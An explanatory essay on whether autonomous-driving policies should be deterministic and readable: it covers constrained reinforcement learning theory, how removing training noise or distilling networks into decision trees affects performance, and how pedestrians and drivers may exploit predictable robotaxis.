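The resulting policy stays within the cost limit, and its return is within a chosen error ε of the best any deterministic policy can achieve. It has memory, because it carries the current demand from one step to the next.

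The computing time grows in proportion to at most

H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³,

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and r the largest reward. This is "polynomial", which theorists regard as efficient, but doubling the number of steps can multiply the time by 128. For 10 steps, 100 states, two actions, a largest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁰. McMahan describes a faster variant, and the formula is for the worst case, but the main value of the result is theoretical.

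The method works for a limit on the expected cost, on the total cost of every possible trip, or on the running total at every moment of every trip. It doesn't work for chance constraints, or for more than one of these limits at once. In those cases, no efficient algorithm can approximate the best policy while fully respecting the limits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) avoids this barrier by letting the policy exceed each limit by a small amount ε. Its algorithm covers chance constraints, deterministic policies with several limits on expected cost, and mixtures of these kinds of limit. McMahan's lay summary gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that must make deterministic decisions while never running out of fuel, keeping its average carbon dioxide emissions low and limiting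 the risk of excessive wear. An engineer who can't accept any excess can set each limit ε lower than the true one, but this may reduce the return or leave no policy that satisfies all the limits.

### How large are the losses in practice?

The examples so far show that losses can be large, but they were designed to show this. In *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022) measured the loss in six standard test problems after adding a limit on average cost. For each problem, they compared stochastic and deterministic policies at three cost limits and from 100 starting beliefs.

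In one of the problems, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100, and opening the other door earns 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a fairly accurate clue but uses more of the cost limit than opening a door. In another problem, a robot on a four-by-four grid has to collect valuable rocks and avoid worthless ones. Checking a rock from a distance uses more of the cost limit than any other action.

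When the number of steps was fixed in advance, determinism made very little difference in four of the six problems. The exceptions were the rock problem and a small maze, which both had only five steps. In the maze, a cost limit could stop the agent from reaching the goal in time. With no time limit, it could take a longer path, and the loss was smaller.

Most of the other problems showed the opposite pattern, with many deterministic policies doing substantially worse than stochastic ones when there was no time limit. Helmeczi and colleagues attribute this to how the policies use actions that carry a penalty, such as listening. When the number of steps is fixed, a deterministic policy can choose different actions at different times, so it can listen early and stop later. With no time limit, their deterministic policies had to take the same action whenever they had the same belief, while a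 stochastic policy could listen on only some of those occasions. Choosing actions by time step therefore gave deterministic policies much of the benefit of randomizing, as remembering the previous day's route did for the van.

In the rock problem, the deterministic policy was within 1 per cent of the stochastic one from at least 80 per cent of the starting beliefs. This figure may be inaccurate because the values compared came from an approximate model with a limited set of beliefs. In a separate test of stochastic policies for the rock problem with no time limit, the model predicted a return of 20.57 at the tightest cost limit, but the return in simulated runs was only 3.09. None of the six problems involved driving, so the results are little evidence of how much performance a car would lose.

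Determinism also increased the computing time for problems with a fixed number of steps. Helmeczi and colleagues tested 100 cost limits per problem and gave the software 1,000 seconds to find each policy. The search for a deterministic policy ran out of time in 23 cases for the tiger problem and 13 for the rock problem, but in none for the other four. When the number of steps was unlimited, the models were much smaller and determinism made no noticeable difference to the computing time.

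### What memory can replace

Memory can often replace chance because a stochastic policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic policies. A car with a stochastic policy could draw all the random numbers it will need before it sets off, and its actions would then be a fixed function of what it observes and remembers. The stochastic policy's expected return is therefore the average of the expected returns of these deterministic policies, weighted by how likely each is to be chosen. At least one of them must do at least as well as the average, so the car could use that one every time.

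This also works for a limit that applies to every possible trip, since every ticket then has to respect the limit. It fails for a limit on the average, because the best ticket may break the limit while others compensate for it. It also requires memory, because a ticket for the shuttle is a sequence of turns, such as "left, right, left, right", and the shuttle has to keep track of its place in the sequence.

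A deterministic policy with memory can do better than any given memoryless random policy, even at a task that seems to need randomness. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that must reach a target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, at the lowest discounted cost. In its example, waiting is free, going to the target costs 1, and later costs count for less. A deterministic policy without memory has to go at once, at a cost of 1, because otherwise it would wait forever. A policy that goes with probability 0.01 at each step is certain to arrive eventually, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its expected cost is only 0.092. Smaller probabilities lower the cost further, so there is no best policy. But a deterministic policy that counts 23 steps and then goes has a cost of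 0.089. It also arrives at a known time, whereas the random policy takes 100 steps on average and sometimes several hundred.

The example also shows why the objective needs care, since few operators would want a vehicle to delay for as long as possible. Savas and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic policy without a clock can keep the cost below a given threshold. They offer an exact method for small problems and a faster approximation for larger ones, which they tested on a simulated robot that delivers a package while avoiding places where it might be attacked.

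Each bit of memory added to a policy can double the number of states to verify, and some kinds of memory are hard to explain. A record of the last turn or the time spent waiting is easy to log and describe, but a neural network's memory may consist of thousands of numbers with no plain meaning. That could be harder to explain than one coin flip at a known place.

For a vehicle that makes many trips, a counter or a better sensor can therefore replace most useful randomness. Randomness is hardest to replace in a single decision under a limit on expected cost, when there is no earlier trip to remember and nothing relevant left to measure. If the van made only one journey, it could not alternate, and a deterministic choice based on the routes alone would earn 4, while choosing by coin flip would earn 7 on average. But with the coin flip, the operator would have to accept an even chance of a trip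 with twice the permitted risk cost, and might reasonably decide that the limit should have applied to each trip from the start.

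## What do learned policies lose when made fixed and readable?

The van and the shuttle lost return under determinism even when their policies were the best available, which learned policies rarely are. To make a learned policy fixed and readable, developers may remove the randomness it needed during training and replace its neural network with a decision tree or table. Removing the randomness often lowers the return only slightly and sometimes raises it. Replacing the network tends to lower the return more as the tree gets smaller.

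### Learning with noise, driving without it

Suppose a car that is learning to merge always waits when the gap is 30 metres. It will never learn that merging there has an expected return of 6.7, compared with 6 for waiting. A stochastic policy tries both actions, and policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that Montenegro and colleagues study, then raise the probability of actions that led to higher returns. If the action is an acceleration, the car might aim for 1 metre per second squared but try 0.8 on one run and 1.2 on another, and the algorithm shifts the aim towards whichever gave the higher return.

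Training therefore maximises the return of μ(s) + ε, but the developers deploy μ(s) alone, and the best μ for one may not be the best for the other. Suppose a car learns to stop at a line. It loses 1 point for each metre it stops short and 9 points for each metre it overshoots, and the training noise shifts its stopping point with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. The best aim is then 0.64 metres short of the line, with an average loss of 0.88 points. With the noise off, the car stops 0.64 metres short every time and loses only 0.64 points. It would lose nothing if it aimed at the line, but the learned policy still leaves a margin for the noise.

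Montenegro and colleagues prove a general limit on this effect. If J_A is the expected return with noise in the actions and J_D the expected return without it, then

|J_D − J_A| ≤ L√d σ,

where d is the number of quantities in the action (two for steering and acceleration) and L measures how sharply the return can change when the actions change. The deployed policy falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most twice this amount. Adding noise to the best deterministic policy costs it at most L√d σ, so the best policy in training is no worse than that, and removing the noise again costs at most another L√d σ. There are also problems in which the shortfall is at least 0.28 L√d σ. Large penalties for collisions tend to make L large, so the guarantee may be weak for a car.

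Developers can't make σ tiny, because the algorithm then learns slowly and may get stuck on a poor policy. In the more favourable of the two cases Montenegro and colleagues analyse, halving σ quadruples their upper limit on the data needed. To get arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy, developers have to reduce σ along with the error they accept, and halving that error multiplies the limit by 32. In tests on three simulated robots, with noise variances from 0.01 to 100, the gap between the two returns widened as the noise grew. The best deployed policies came from variances of 1 or 10.

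In their 2025 extension, Montenegro and colleagues add limits on other costs, such as wear on the engine. Their algorithm in effect minimises

J₀ + (1/2ω) Σᵢ max(0, Jᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where J₀ is the expected return with its sign reversed, Jᵢ is the expected value of cost i, bᵢ is its limit, and ω is a small number that the developers choose. The second term is zero while the policy respects every limit and grows with the square of any excess. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, they prove that the algorithm approaches the best deterministic policy for the constrained problem once the noise is off. The limits still apply to averages, so that policy may earn less than a stochastic one, as the van's did. Switching off the noise also changes the costs, so a car that just meets a limit in training may exceed it on the road.

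A system can learn without any noise in its policy. Montenegro and colleagues describe a method by Rozada and colleagues that relies on randomness in the environment to vary the system's experience. The amount of data this method needs grows as 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the accepted error, so halving the error requires 262,144 times as much data.

### Forty agents and eleven ways to act

These bounds apply to noise added to a continuous quantity. When a policy chooses among separate options, removing the randomness means always taking the most likely one, which can change the policy drastically. For example, a car that merges with probability 0.51 would then always merge.

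Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, measured the effect in eight Atari video games. They trained five agents per game with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and had each agent play 100 episodes under each of 11 rules for choosing actions. Under one rule, the agent always took the most likely action. Under five others, it sampled actions at temperatures from 0.1 to 10, where a temperature of 1 reproduces the policy as trained. The remaining five rules flattened the probabilities, dropped the least likely actions, or did both.

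| Game | Deterministic | As trained | Effect of removing randomness | Best of the ten random rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | −5% | 1,106 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | +2% | 98.1 |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | −25% | 242 |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | +14% | 787 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | −3% | 22.1 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | +66% | 31,318 |
| Pong | 21.00 | 20.84 | +1% | 20.99 |
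| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | +62% | 3,778 |

Removing the randomness raised the average score in five games and lowered it in three. Jang and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the best random rule in each game, which the deterministic policy beat only in Boxing, Pong and Qbert. It lost by the most in Breakout, where sampling at a temperature of 0.5 scored 57 per cent more. This comparison favours the random rules, because the highest of ten averages is probably partly luck. In Enduro, the best random rule won by 12 points, which is about what chance alone would produce.

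Deterministic play was steadier in Qbert but less steady in Breakout. In Qbert, the standard deviation of the scores was 18 per cent of their mean for the deterministic policy and 68 per cent for the policy as trained. In Breakout, the figures were 96 and 72 per cent. Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness gets an agent out of repetitive loops or helps it with situations that look alike, which was the shuttle's problem. Early Atari researchers kept a small share of actions random in their tests, for instance 5 per cent, to prevent such loops.

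Policies with too much randomness did badly in every game. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the value function, the agent's forecast of its return, because unlikely actions usually turned out worse than it predicted. That evidence is weaker than they claim, because the forecast is an average over the policy's own actions, so even a perfect forecast will be too high for actions the policy has learned to avoid. In the merging example, the average is 6.49, and waiting always returns 0.49 less.

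Driving studies often report only the deterministic version. In *Beta-Distributed Proximal Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving with Grad-CAM Explainability*, Pedrazzini, Zangirolami and colleagues trained a simulated car with randomly sampled steering and tested it with the most likely steering angle, so their results don't show what was lost by removing the randomness. Their paper does show that there can be more than one way to remove it. The usual Gaussian distribution has its peak at its mean. They prefer the Beta distribution, which stays within the steering limits and can be asymmetric, so its peak and mean can differ. One of their example curves, rescaled to a steering range from −1 to 1, has its peak at 0.75 and its mean at 0.6, and a developer has to decide which of the two the car will use.

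### Left or right of the pole

The choice between the average action and the likeliest one can decide whether the car crashes. One of Pedrazzini and colleagues' tasks was to steer round a pole in the middle of the car's path. Suppose a policy learns this from human drivers instead, half of whom pass 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. The car needs to be at least 1 metre off centre to miss the pole. If a is its distance to the right of centre and training minimises the average squared error, the policy minimises

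½(a + 2)² + ½(a − 2)² = a² + 4.

The minimum is at a = 0, so the car drives into the pole. Engineers call this mode averaging. Each cluster of demonstrations is a mode, and the average lies between them, where nobody drove. If 60 per cent of the drivers had passed on the right, the minimum would be 0.4 metres to the right, and the car would still hit the pole.

Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. A Gaussian policy fitted to the evenly split demonstrations has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 metres, so it hits the pole 38 per cent of the time. With the noise switched off, it always takes the mean action and hits the pole every time.

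A better policy assigns a probability and a separate path to each option, then follows the most likely option's path. If 60 per cent of the drivers passed on the right, the car passes 2 metres to the right every time. This policy is deterministic, and it loses nothing by never going left if both sides are equally good. Like the merging car, it needs a rule for ties and some tendency to keep to its previous choice.

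The result can also depend on how the designers divide up the options. If they split "pass on the right" into a narrow and a wide version with 30 per cent each, "pass on the left" becomes the most common option with 40 per cent. The car still misses the pole, but the explanation "most drivers go this way" would be false, because 60 per cent pass on the right.

### Extracting a tree

Always choosing the network's most likely action makes a policy deterministic but no easier to read. Policy distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy. A decision tree consists of tests, such as whether the gap is under 28 metres. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the action.

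The standard algorithm for extracting trees is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, and obtain its estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action.
2. Run the network's policy and record each state it visits, with the action it takes there.
3. Resample these records so that a state appears more often if a wrong action there would be costly. Its weight is the difference between the Q values of the network's action and the worst action.
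4. Train a tree on the resampled records.
5. Run the tree. In each state it reaches, record the action that the network would have taken, add these records to the others, and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 5 comes from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. A tree makes mistakes that take it into states the network would never have reached, so it needs examples of how to recover from them. The weighting is new. At the 30-metre gap, the wrong choice is worse than the right one by 6.7 − 6 = 0.7. At a gap where merging would certainly cause a collision, the difference is 6 + 320 = 326, so that state gets about 466 times as much weight.

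Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a small artificial problem. One policy differs from the network in a single state and gets zero return, while another differs in almost every state and gets nearly the full return. The percentage of states in which a tree matches its network is therefore a poor guide to how well the tree performs.

When a network gives only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q values. A state with a 70–30 split then gets a weight of 0.85, and one with a 99.9–0.1 split gets 6.9. Developers who plan to extract a tree should therefore keep these probabilities, even if the deployed policy will never sample actions from them.

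| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return | What Bastani and colleagues verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five states can change before the action does |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

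In Atari Pong, DAgger needed a decision tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, over ten times as many as VIPER. Neither tree is necessarily the smallest possible, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act at the same time.

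Verifying the trees was much faster than verifying a comparable network. The tree took under 3 seconds for each of the five Atari Pong states. For the network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Verifying the tree also produces a contrastive explanation, because the calculation finds the nearest state in which the tree would act differently.

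The simplified Pong tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network handled that case correctly, so the conversion probably introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues fixed it by adding one question at the top of the tree, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A repair this simple would hardly have been possible in the network.

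The cart proof was more limited, relying on a linear approximation of the cart's motion. Both the tree and the network failed a separate test for stability, which requires the cart and pole to settle down over time. They failed because the reward had only required the pole to stay up. Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree from a different controller to achieve stability.

### Trees that drive

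Developers can train a decision tree directly instead of copying a network. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, using trees with a short formula at each leaf. A typical formula sets the acceleration from two measurements. Training adds noise to the formula's output, and the deployed tree uses the output without the noise.

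Policy-gradient methods need a policy whose output changes gradually with its parameters, but the answer to a yes-or-no question switches abruptly. Earlier researchers therefore trained "soft" trees, which follow both branches to different degrees and combine the results, and converted them to yes-or-no trees afterwards. The conversion could drastically reduce performance. In a lane-keeping task, Paleja and colleagues' version of such a tree scored 465 before conversion and −43,526 after it. Their own method uses yes-or-no questions throughout training and treats them as gradual only when calculating how to adjust the parameters, so the trained tree needs no conversion.

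They tested it on lane keeping and three traffic tasks in which the car must keep the traffic around it flowing smoothly. The table compares a large network, a tree with two measurements per leaf that learned directly, and a tree distilled from the network with DAgger.

| Task | Network (69,000–83,000 parameters) | Directly trained tree (125–205) | Distilled tree (46–122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 478 | 459 | 395 |
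| Single-lane ring road | 121.7 | 121.9 | 121.5 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,012 | 1,280 | 1,249 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,104 | 1,089 | 1,114 |

The trees lost little on these tasks, apart from the distilled tree in lane keeping. Paleja and colleagues say that theirs outperformed networks by up to 33 per cent. That figure is for the multi-lane road, and the baseline is the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. Against the best of the three, the gain was about 3 per cent.

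Each directly trained tree had 16 leaves, so a decision takes about four questions and one formula. Verifying a property is also straightforward. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a longer version of the work, gives the example of a car that should never accelerate at more than 5 metres per second squared when a person is within 5 metres. To check this, an engineer can find the leaves the car might reach in that situation and calculate the highest output of each leaf's formula.

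The same paper argues that such trees can approximate any continuous policy if they have enough leaves. In principle, then, a tree doesn't have to lose any performance, but it may need so many leaves that it becomes unreadable.

### Thirty entries for a gearbox

Car makers already use many fixed look-up tables that people can read. Engineers still tune these by hand because the industry's software safety standard, ISO 26262, makes no provision for machine learning, according to *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, some of them from Bosch, trained networks to choose the gear in a simulated automatic car from its speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The reward favoured low fuel use and keeping to a prescribed speed.

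They evaluated each network at 100 values of each of its three inputs, a million combinations in all, and trained decision trees of limited depth on the results. They then turned each tree into a table. The tree's thresholds divide each input into ranges, and the table has one entry for each combination of ranges. One tree of depth three had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

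| Policy | Miles per gallon | Speed faults (up to 10 allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing control software | 38.76 | 8 |

The 30-entry table kept only about a quarter of the network's improvement in fuel economy, though it followed the prescribed speed better. Trees consistently matched the 34 original networks at a depth of about nine. A tree of that depth can have up to 511 thresholds, and if they were spread evenly over the three inputs, the resulting table would have about 5 million entries. Trees of depth 3 also did worse on driving patterns not included in training, while trees of depth 6 behaved much like the networks.

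Reading the table revealed a fault. Above about 40 km/h with light pedal pressure, it selects gear 8, except when the engine speed exceeds 3,667 rpm. It then selects gear 5, which would make the engine turn even faster. In the test drive, the tree shifted down to gear 5 while both the network and the existing software stayed in gear 8. An engineer can change that entry to 8 and rerun the test.

Both the network and the tree changed gear much more often than the existing software, because the reward didn't take comfort or wear into account. This weakness is easier to see in a recording of a drive than in any of the table's 30 entries.

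### When is a tree too large to read?

Tracing one decision is much easier than understanding a whole policy. The Atari Pong tree has 384 questions, but any one decision would need only about nine if the tree were evenly balanced. An investigator could follow those nine without being able to predict what the tree would do in other situations. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction about VIPER's trees, whose rules always give an explanation even though people can't work through the calculations of a deep tree themselves.

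No study described here establishes a maximum readable size. Laflamme and colleagues say there is no clear limit for tables. Paleja and colleagues say it is unclear how depth and the length of the leaf formulas relate to interpretability, and they had yet to test whether people could predict their trees' decisions. Readability also depends on what a tree measures. All these trees use measurements with plain meanings, such as speed or the position of a ball. A small tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would be useless to a passenger.

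If the tree controls the car, its explanations are exact. Some developers may prefer to deploy the network, which performs better, and use the tree only to explain it, but then the explanations can be false. The simplified Pong tree missed balls that the network would have hit, and the gearbox tree chose a gear that the network didn't.

Even when the tree and the network choose the same action, they may base it on different inputs. Suppose that in the training data, lorries approach fast mainly when the gap is also short. The tree might learn to wait because of the lorry's speed, while the network responds to the gap. Both wait in nearly every recorded case, so comparing their actions would show almost perfect agreement. To find out whether the tree's explanation holds for the network, an engineer has to change the lorry's speed while keeping the gap fixed, and check whether the network still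 waits.

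## Can other road users exploit a predictable car?

If an engineer can read a car's rules, pedestrians and other drivers can probably learn them. People who know that a car always brakes for anyone in the road have little reason to wait for it. One possible remedy from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, is for the car to sometimes keep going, at random, but a deterministic policy rules this out.

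### The price of stepping out

Suppose a pedestrian who waits loses 2 points, one who steps out in front of a yielding car loses nothing, and a collision costs 100. If the car always yields, stepping out is the best choice every time. If pedestrians know that the car keeps going with probability q, stepping out costs 100q on average. The two choices are equally good when

100q = 2, or q = 0.02.

A pedestrian who does this calculation waits if the risk of a collision is above 2 per cent. The more she fears a collision, the smaller the risk that deters her. If she would give up a million seconds to avoid a collision and loses ten seconds by waiting, a risk of 1 in 100,000 is enough to deter her.

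Game theorists call a random choice between actions a mixed strategy. Suppose the car also loses 2 by yielding and 100 in a collision. The game then has three equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the mixed equilibrium, each side goes with probability 0.02. They collide in one meeting in 2,500, both yield in 96 per cent of meetings, and each loses 2 on average, which is no better than always yielding. In the other two equilibria, which are deterministic, one side always goes and the other always yields. There are no collisions, and the total loss is half as large. A traffic light or a priority rule can therefore work better than a mixed strategy, provided that pedestrians believe the car will go when it has priority.

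The choice also has to be unpredictable only to the pedestrian, so a deterministic rule based on the milliseconds of the car's clock, like the one for the van's route, would deter her as well as a random choice would.

### Two models of the crossing

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises an analysis of crosswalks that appeared in print in 2018. The analysis uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car would remove that risk, so they could cross with impunity. Its passenger would feel as if "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to a line from the paper quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving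 cars*. Cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or give pedestrians more of the street. In a third scenario, reported in TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*, some travellers go back to driving themselves because it is faster.

The argument assumes that the cars obey the law and always yield, that they have room to brake, and that pedestrians know this. Pedestrians must also be able to recognise a self-driving car. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball accepts that they may keep waiting as long as they can't tell which cars have human drivers.

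*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the whole approach to a crossing point as a series of small games. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the rules. A car and a pedestrian head for the same point, and on each turn each moves one or two squares without knowing the other's choice. They collide if both are within one square of the point at the same time. They can't steer or stop completely, they can communicate only through their speed, and each knows how bad delays and collisions would be for the other. The solution works backwards from the crossing point, using the value of each possible next position as a payoff in the current game.

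If both players are three squares away, they collide unless one goes fast and the other slows down. Each would rather go fast, so each slows down with a probability close to one-half, and about half of these meetings end in a collision. Players rarely reach this position, because either can yield earlier. Randomness also breaks ties here, since two players with the same deterministic policy would always make the same choice from matching positions. A rule about who goes first would break ties without these collisions.

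Camara and Fox conclude in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) that a car that never risks contact will make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian exploits it. Playing the game optimally lets the car make progress, but with a small probability of hitting someone.

### Twenty-seven pedestrians and a slow vehicle

Soni and Fox tested the model with a real vehicle, which drew its speed at random from the model's strategy. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers took very small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment.

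The probability that a pedestrian had yielded rose with proximity, much as the model predicts. In the best fit, a collision was equivalent to only three seconds of delay, perhaps because nobody expected to get hurt, or because the figure partly measures discomfort at a near miss. In an earlier virtual-reality experiment, which allowed simulated collisions, the equivalent delay was close to infinite. The new experiment had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, so it doesn't show that randomness made anyone more willing to wait.

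The passenger had to cut the power three times. Each time, the volunteer admitted deliberately testing the passenger and said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. This is a small but direct example of people exploiting a guaranteed stop.

### How people treat robotaxis

Drivers seem to cut in more closely in front of robotaxis than in front of human-driven cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human-driven cars. At similar speeds, the difference was still 1.7 metres.

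It is less clear that these cut-ins are exploitation. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of Waymo cars (9 per cent against 14). The Waymo was closing on the other car in only 61 of the 706 cases, so most of the gaps were not shrinking. Alhuraish and colleagues could not observe drivers' intentions, and they note that Waymo's longer following distances may make such cut-ins possible. They recommend an extra 2-metre margin, which might give other drivers more room to cut in. They also ask whether self-driving cars should vary their behaviour slightly to discourage exploitation.

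One passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said of the robotaxi that "other cars dare to cut in front of it", and another said that robotaxis in Wuhan keep braking hard for drivers who change lanes.

The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a survey of 493 people in Australia who were more willing to cross in front of self-driving cars than human-driven ones in risky situations. But in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), only 0.65 per cent of participants said they would cross immediately in front of a driverless car, and 41 per cent said they would wait for it to stop. The share who would cross immediately rose to 8.5 per cent when the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians. Pedestrians have to trust a car to yield before they can exploit it, and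 a display can create that trust.

A few people go much further and block or attack the cars. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) relays a report of a man who blocked the cars and threw eggs at them. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger left helpless during an act of vandalism.

Even so, robotaxis have not come to a standstill. Lorinc cites figures from California's regulator showing almost 300,000 Waymo trips a week in March 2026. One reason is that the cars don't always yield. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that a *Washington Post* columnist recorded more than a dozen cases of Waymo cars passing him as he tried to use a crosswalk. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo's explanation was partly that a car might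 not stop if the cars beside it don't.

Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a senior director says that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped lorry, for example. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the crosswalk. None of these changes requires the cars to choose actions at random. The cars were exploitable because they yielded too readily, and a different fixed rule can correct that.

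Waymo (2026) reports that through March 2026 its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That figure combines driving from before and after the changes, so it can't isolate their effect. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

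### Deterrence without dice

Deliberately programming a car to have a chance of hitting someone would be very hard to defend. Some people, including small children, step out without judging whether the car will stop. If one pedestrian in 1,000 does this and the car keeps going 3 per cent of the time, it will hit someone in about one in 33,000 encounters with pedestrians. With one such encounter on each of Waymo's 300,000 weekly trips in California, that would be nine people a week.

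Camara and Fox call this solution undesirable and unethical. They warn that the law might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated murder. Even without such a decision, a collision can bring federal scrutiny, as it did after a robotaxi hit a child in January 2026 (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

Camara and Fox propose milder but more frequent penalties, such as driving uncomfortably close to a pedestrian who pushes in front of the car. In the model, these penalties can replace the threat of a collision. But a machine would still be penalizing members of the public, and they consider the legal status of such penalties unclear.

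Physics provides some deterrence by itself. Without swerving, a car can't avoid a pedestrian who steps out closer than its stopping distance,

d = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second, with a half-second reaction and μ = 0.7, d is about 12 metres. A deterministic car that holds its speed until someone steps out, then brakes as hard as it can, therefore gives people good reason not to step out late, though it always tries to stop. If it slows to 5 metres per second whenever someone stands near the kerb, d falls to about 4 metres and much of the deterrent disappears. The slower car is safer for a child who runs out, however, so firmness has a cost even without randomness. Formal rules for right of way and safe distance can specify when a car should hold its speed.

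Fines can deter pedestrians just as the threat of a collision does. In the pedestrian's calculation, a 10 per cent chance of a 20-point penalty carries the same expected loss as a 2 per cent chance of a collision. Robotaxis already carry cameras that could supply the evidence. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* considers automated fines politically impossible in the West, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because several places have decriminalised jaywalking, including California in 2023 and New York City in 2024. It considers social disapproval more promising, perhaps reinforced by a loud alarm, but offers little evidence that this would work on a large scale.

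### Predictable and legible motion

Most road users want to avoid the car rather than exploit it, and predictable motion helps them do so. If a merging car chooses randomly between two actions with 70–30 odds, the lorry driver behind must be ready for both. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. If other drivers' mistakes are the main danger, preventing exploitation is not worth making the car harder to anticipate.

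An assertive car need not be harder to anticipate. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, Waymo's David Margines expected a trade-off between following every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time, but found none. He argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. Margines is describing his own company's product, but his argument fits the game, since a car that hesitates when it has priority leaves everyone unsure who will go first.

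The roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable from legible motion in 2013. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, so P(motion | goal) is high. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly, so P(goal | motion so far) is high.

Suppose a pedestrian thinks an approaching car is equally likely to yield or keep going. Of the cars that will yield, she expects 60 per cent to slow gently and 20 per cent to brake early and firmly. Of those that won't, she expects 30 per cent to slow gently and 1 per cent to brake early and firmly. She would therefore be 67 per cent confident that a car will yield if it slowed gently, and 95 per cent confident if it braked early and firmly. Gentle slowing is the more predictable way to yield, but early braking is more legible because it makes the car's intention clearer.

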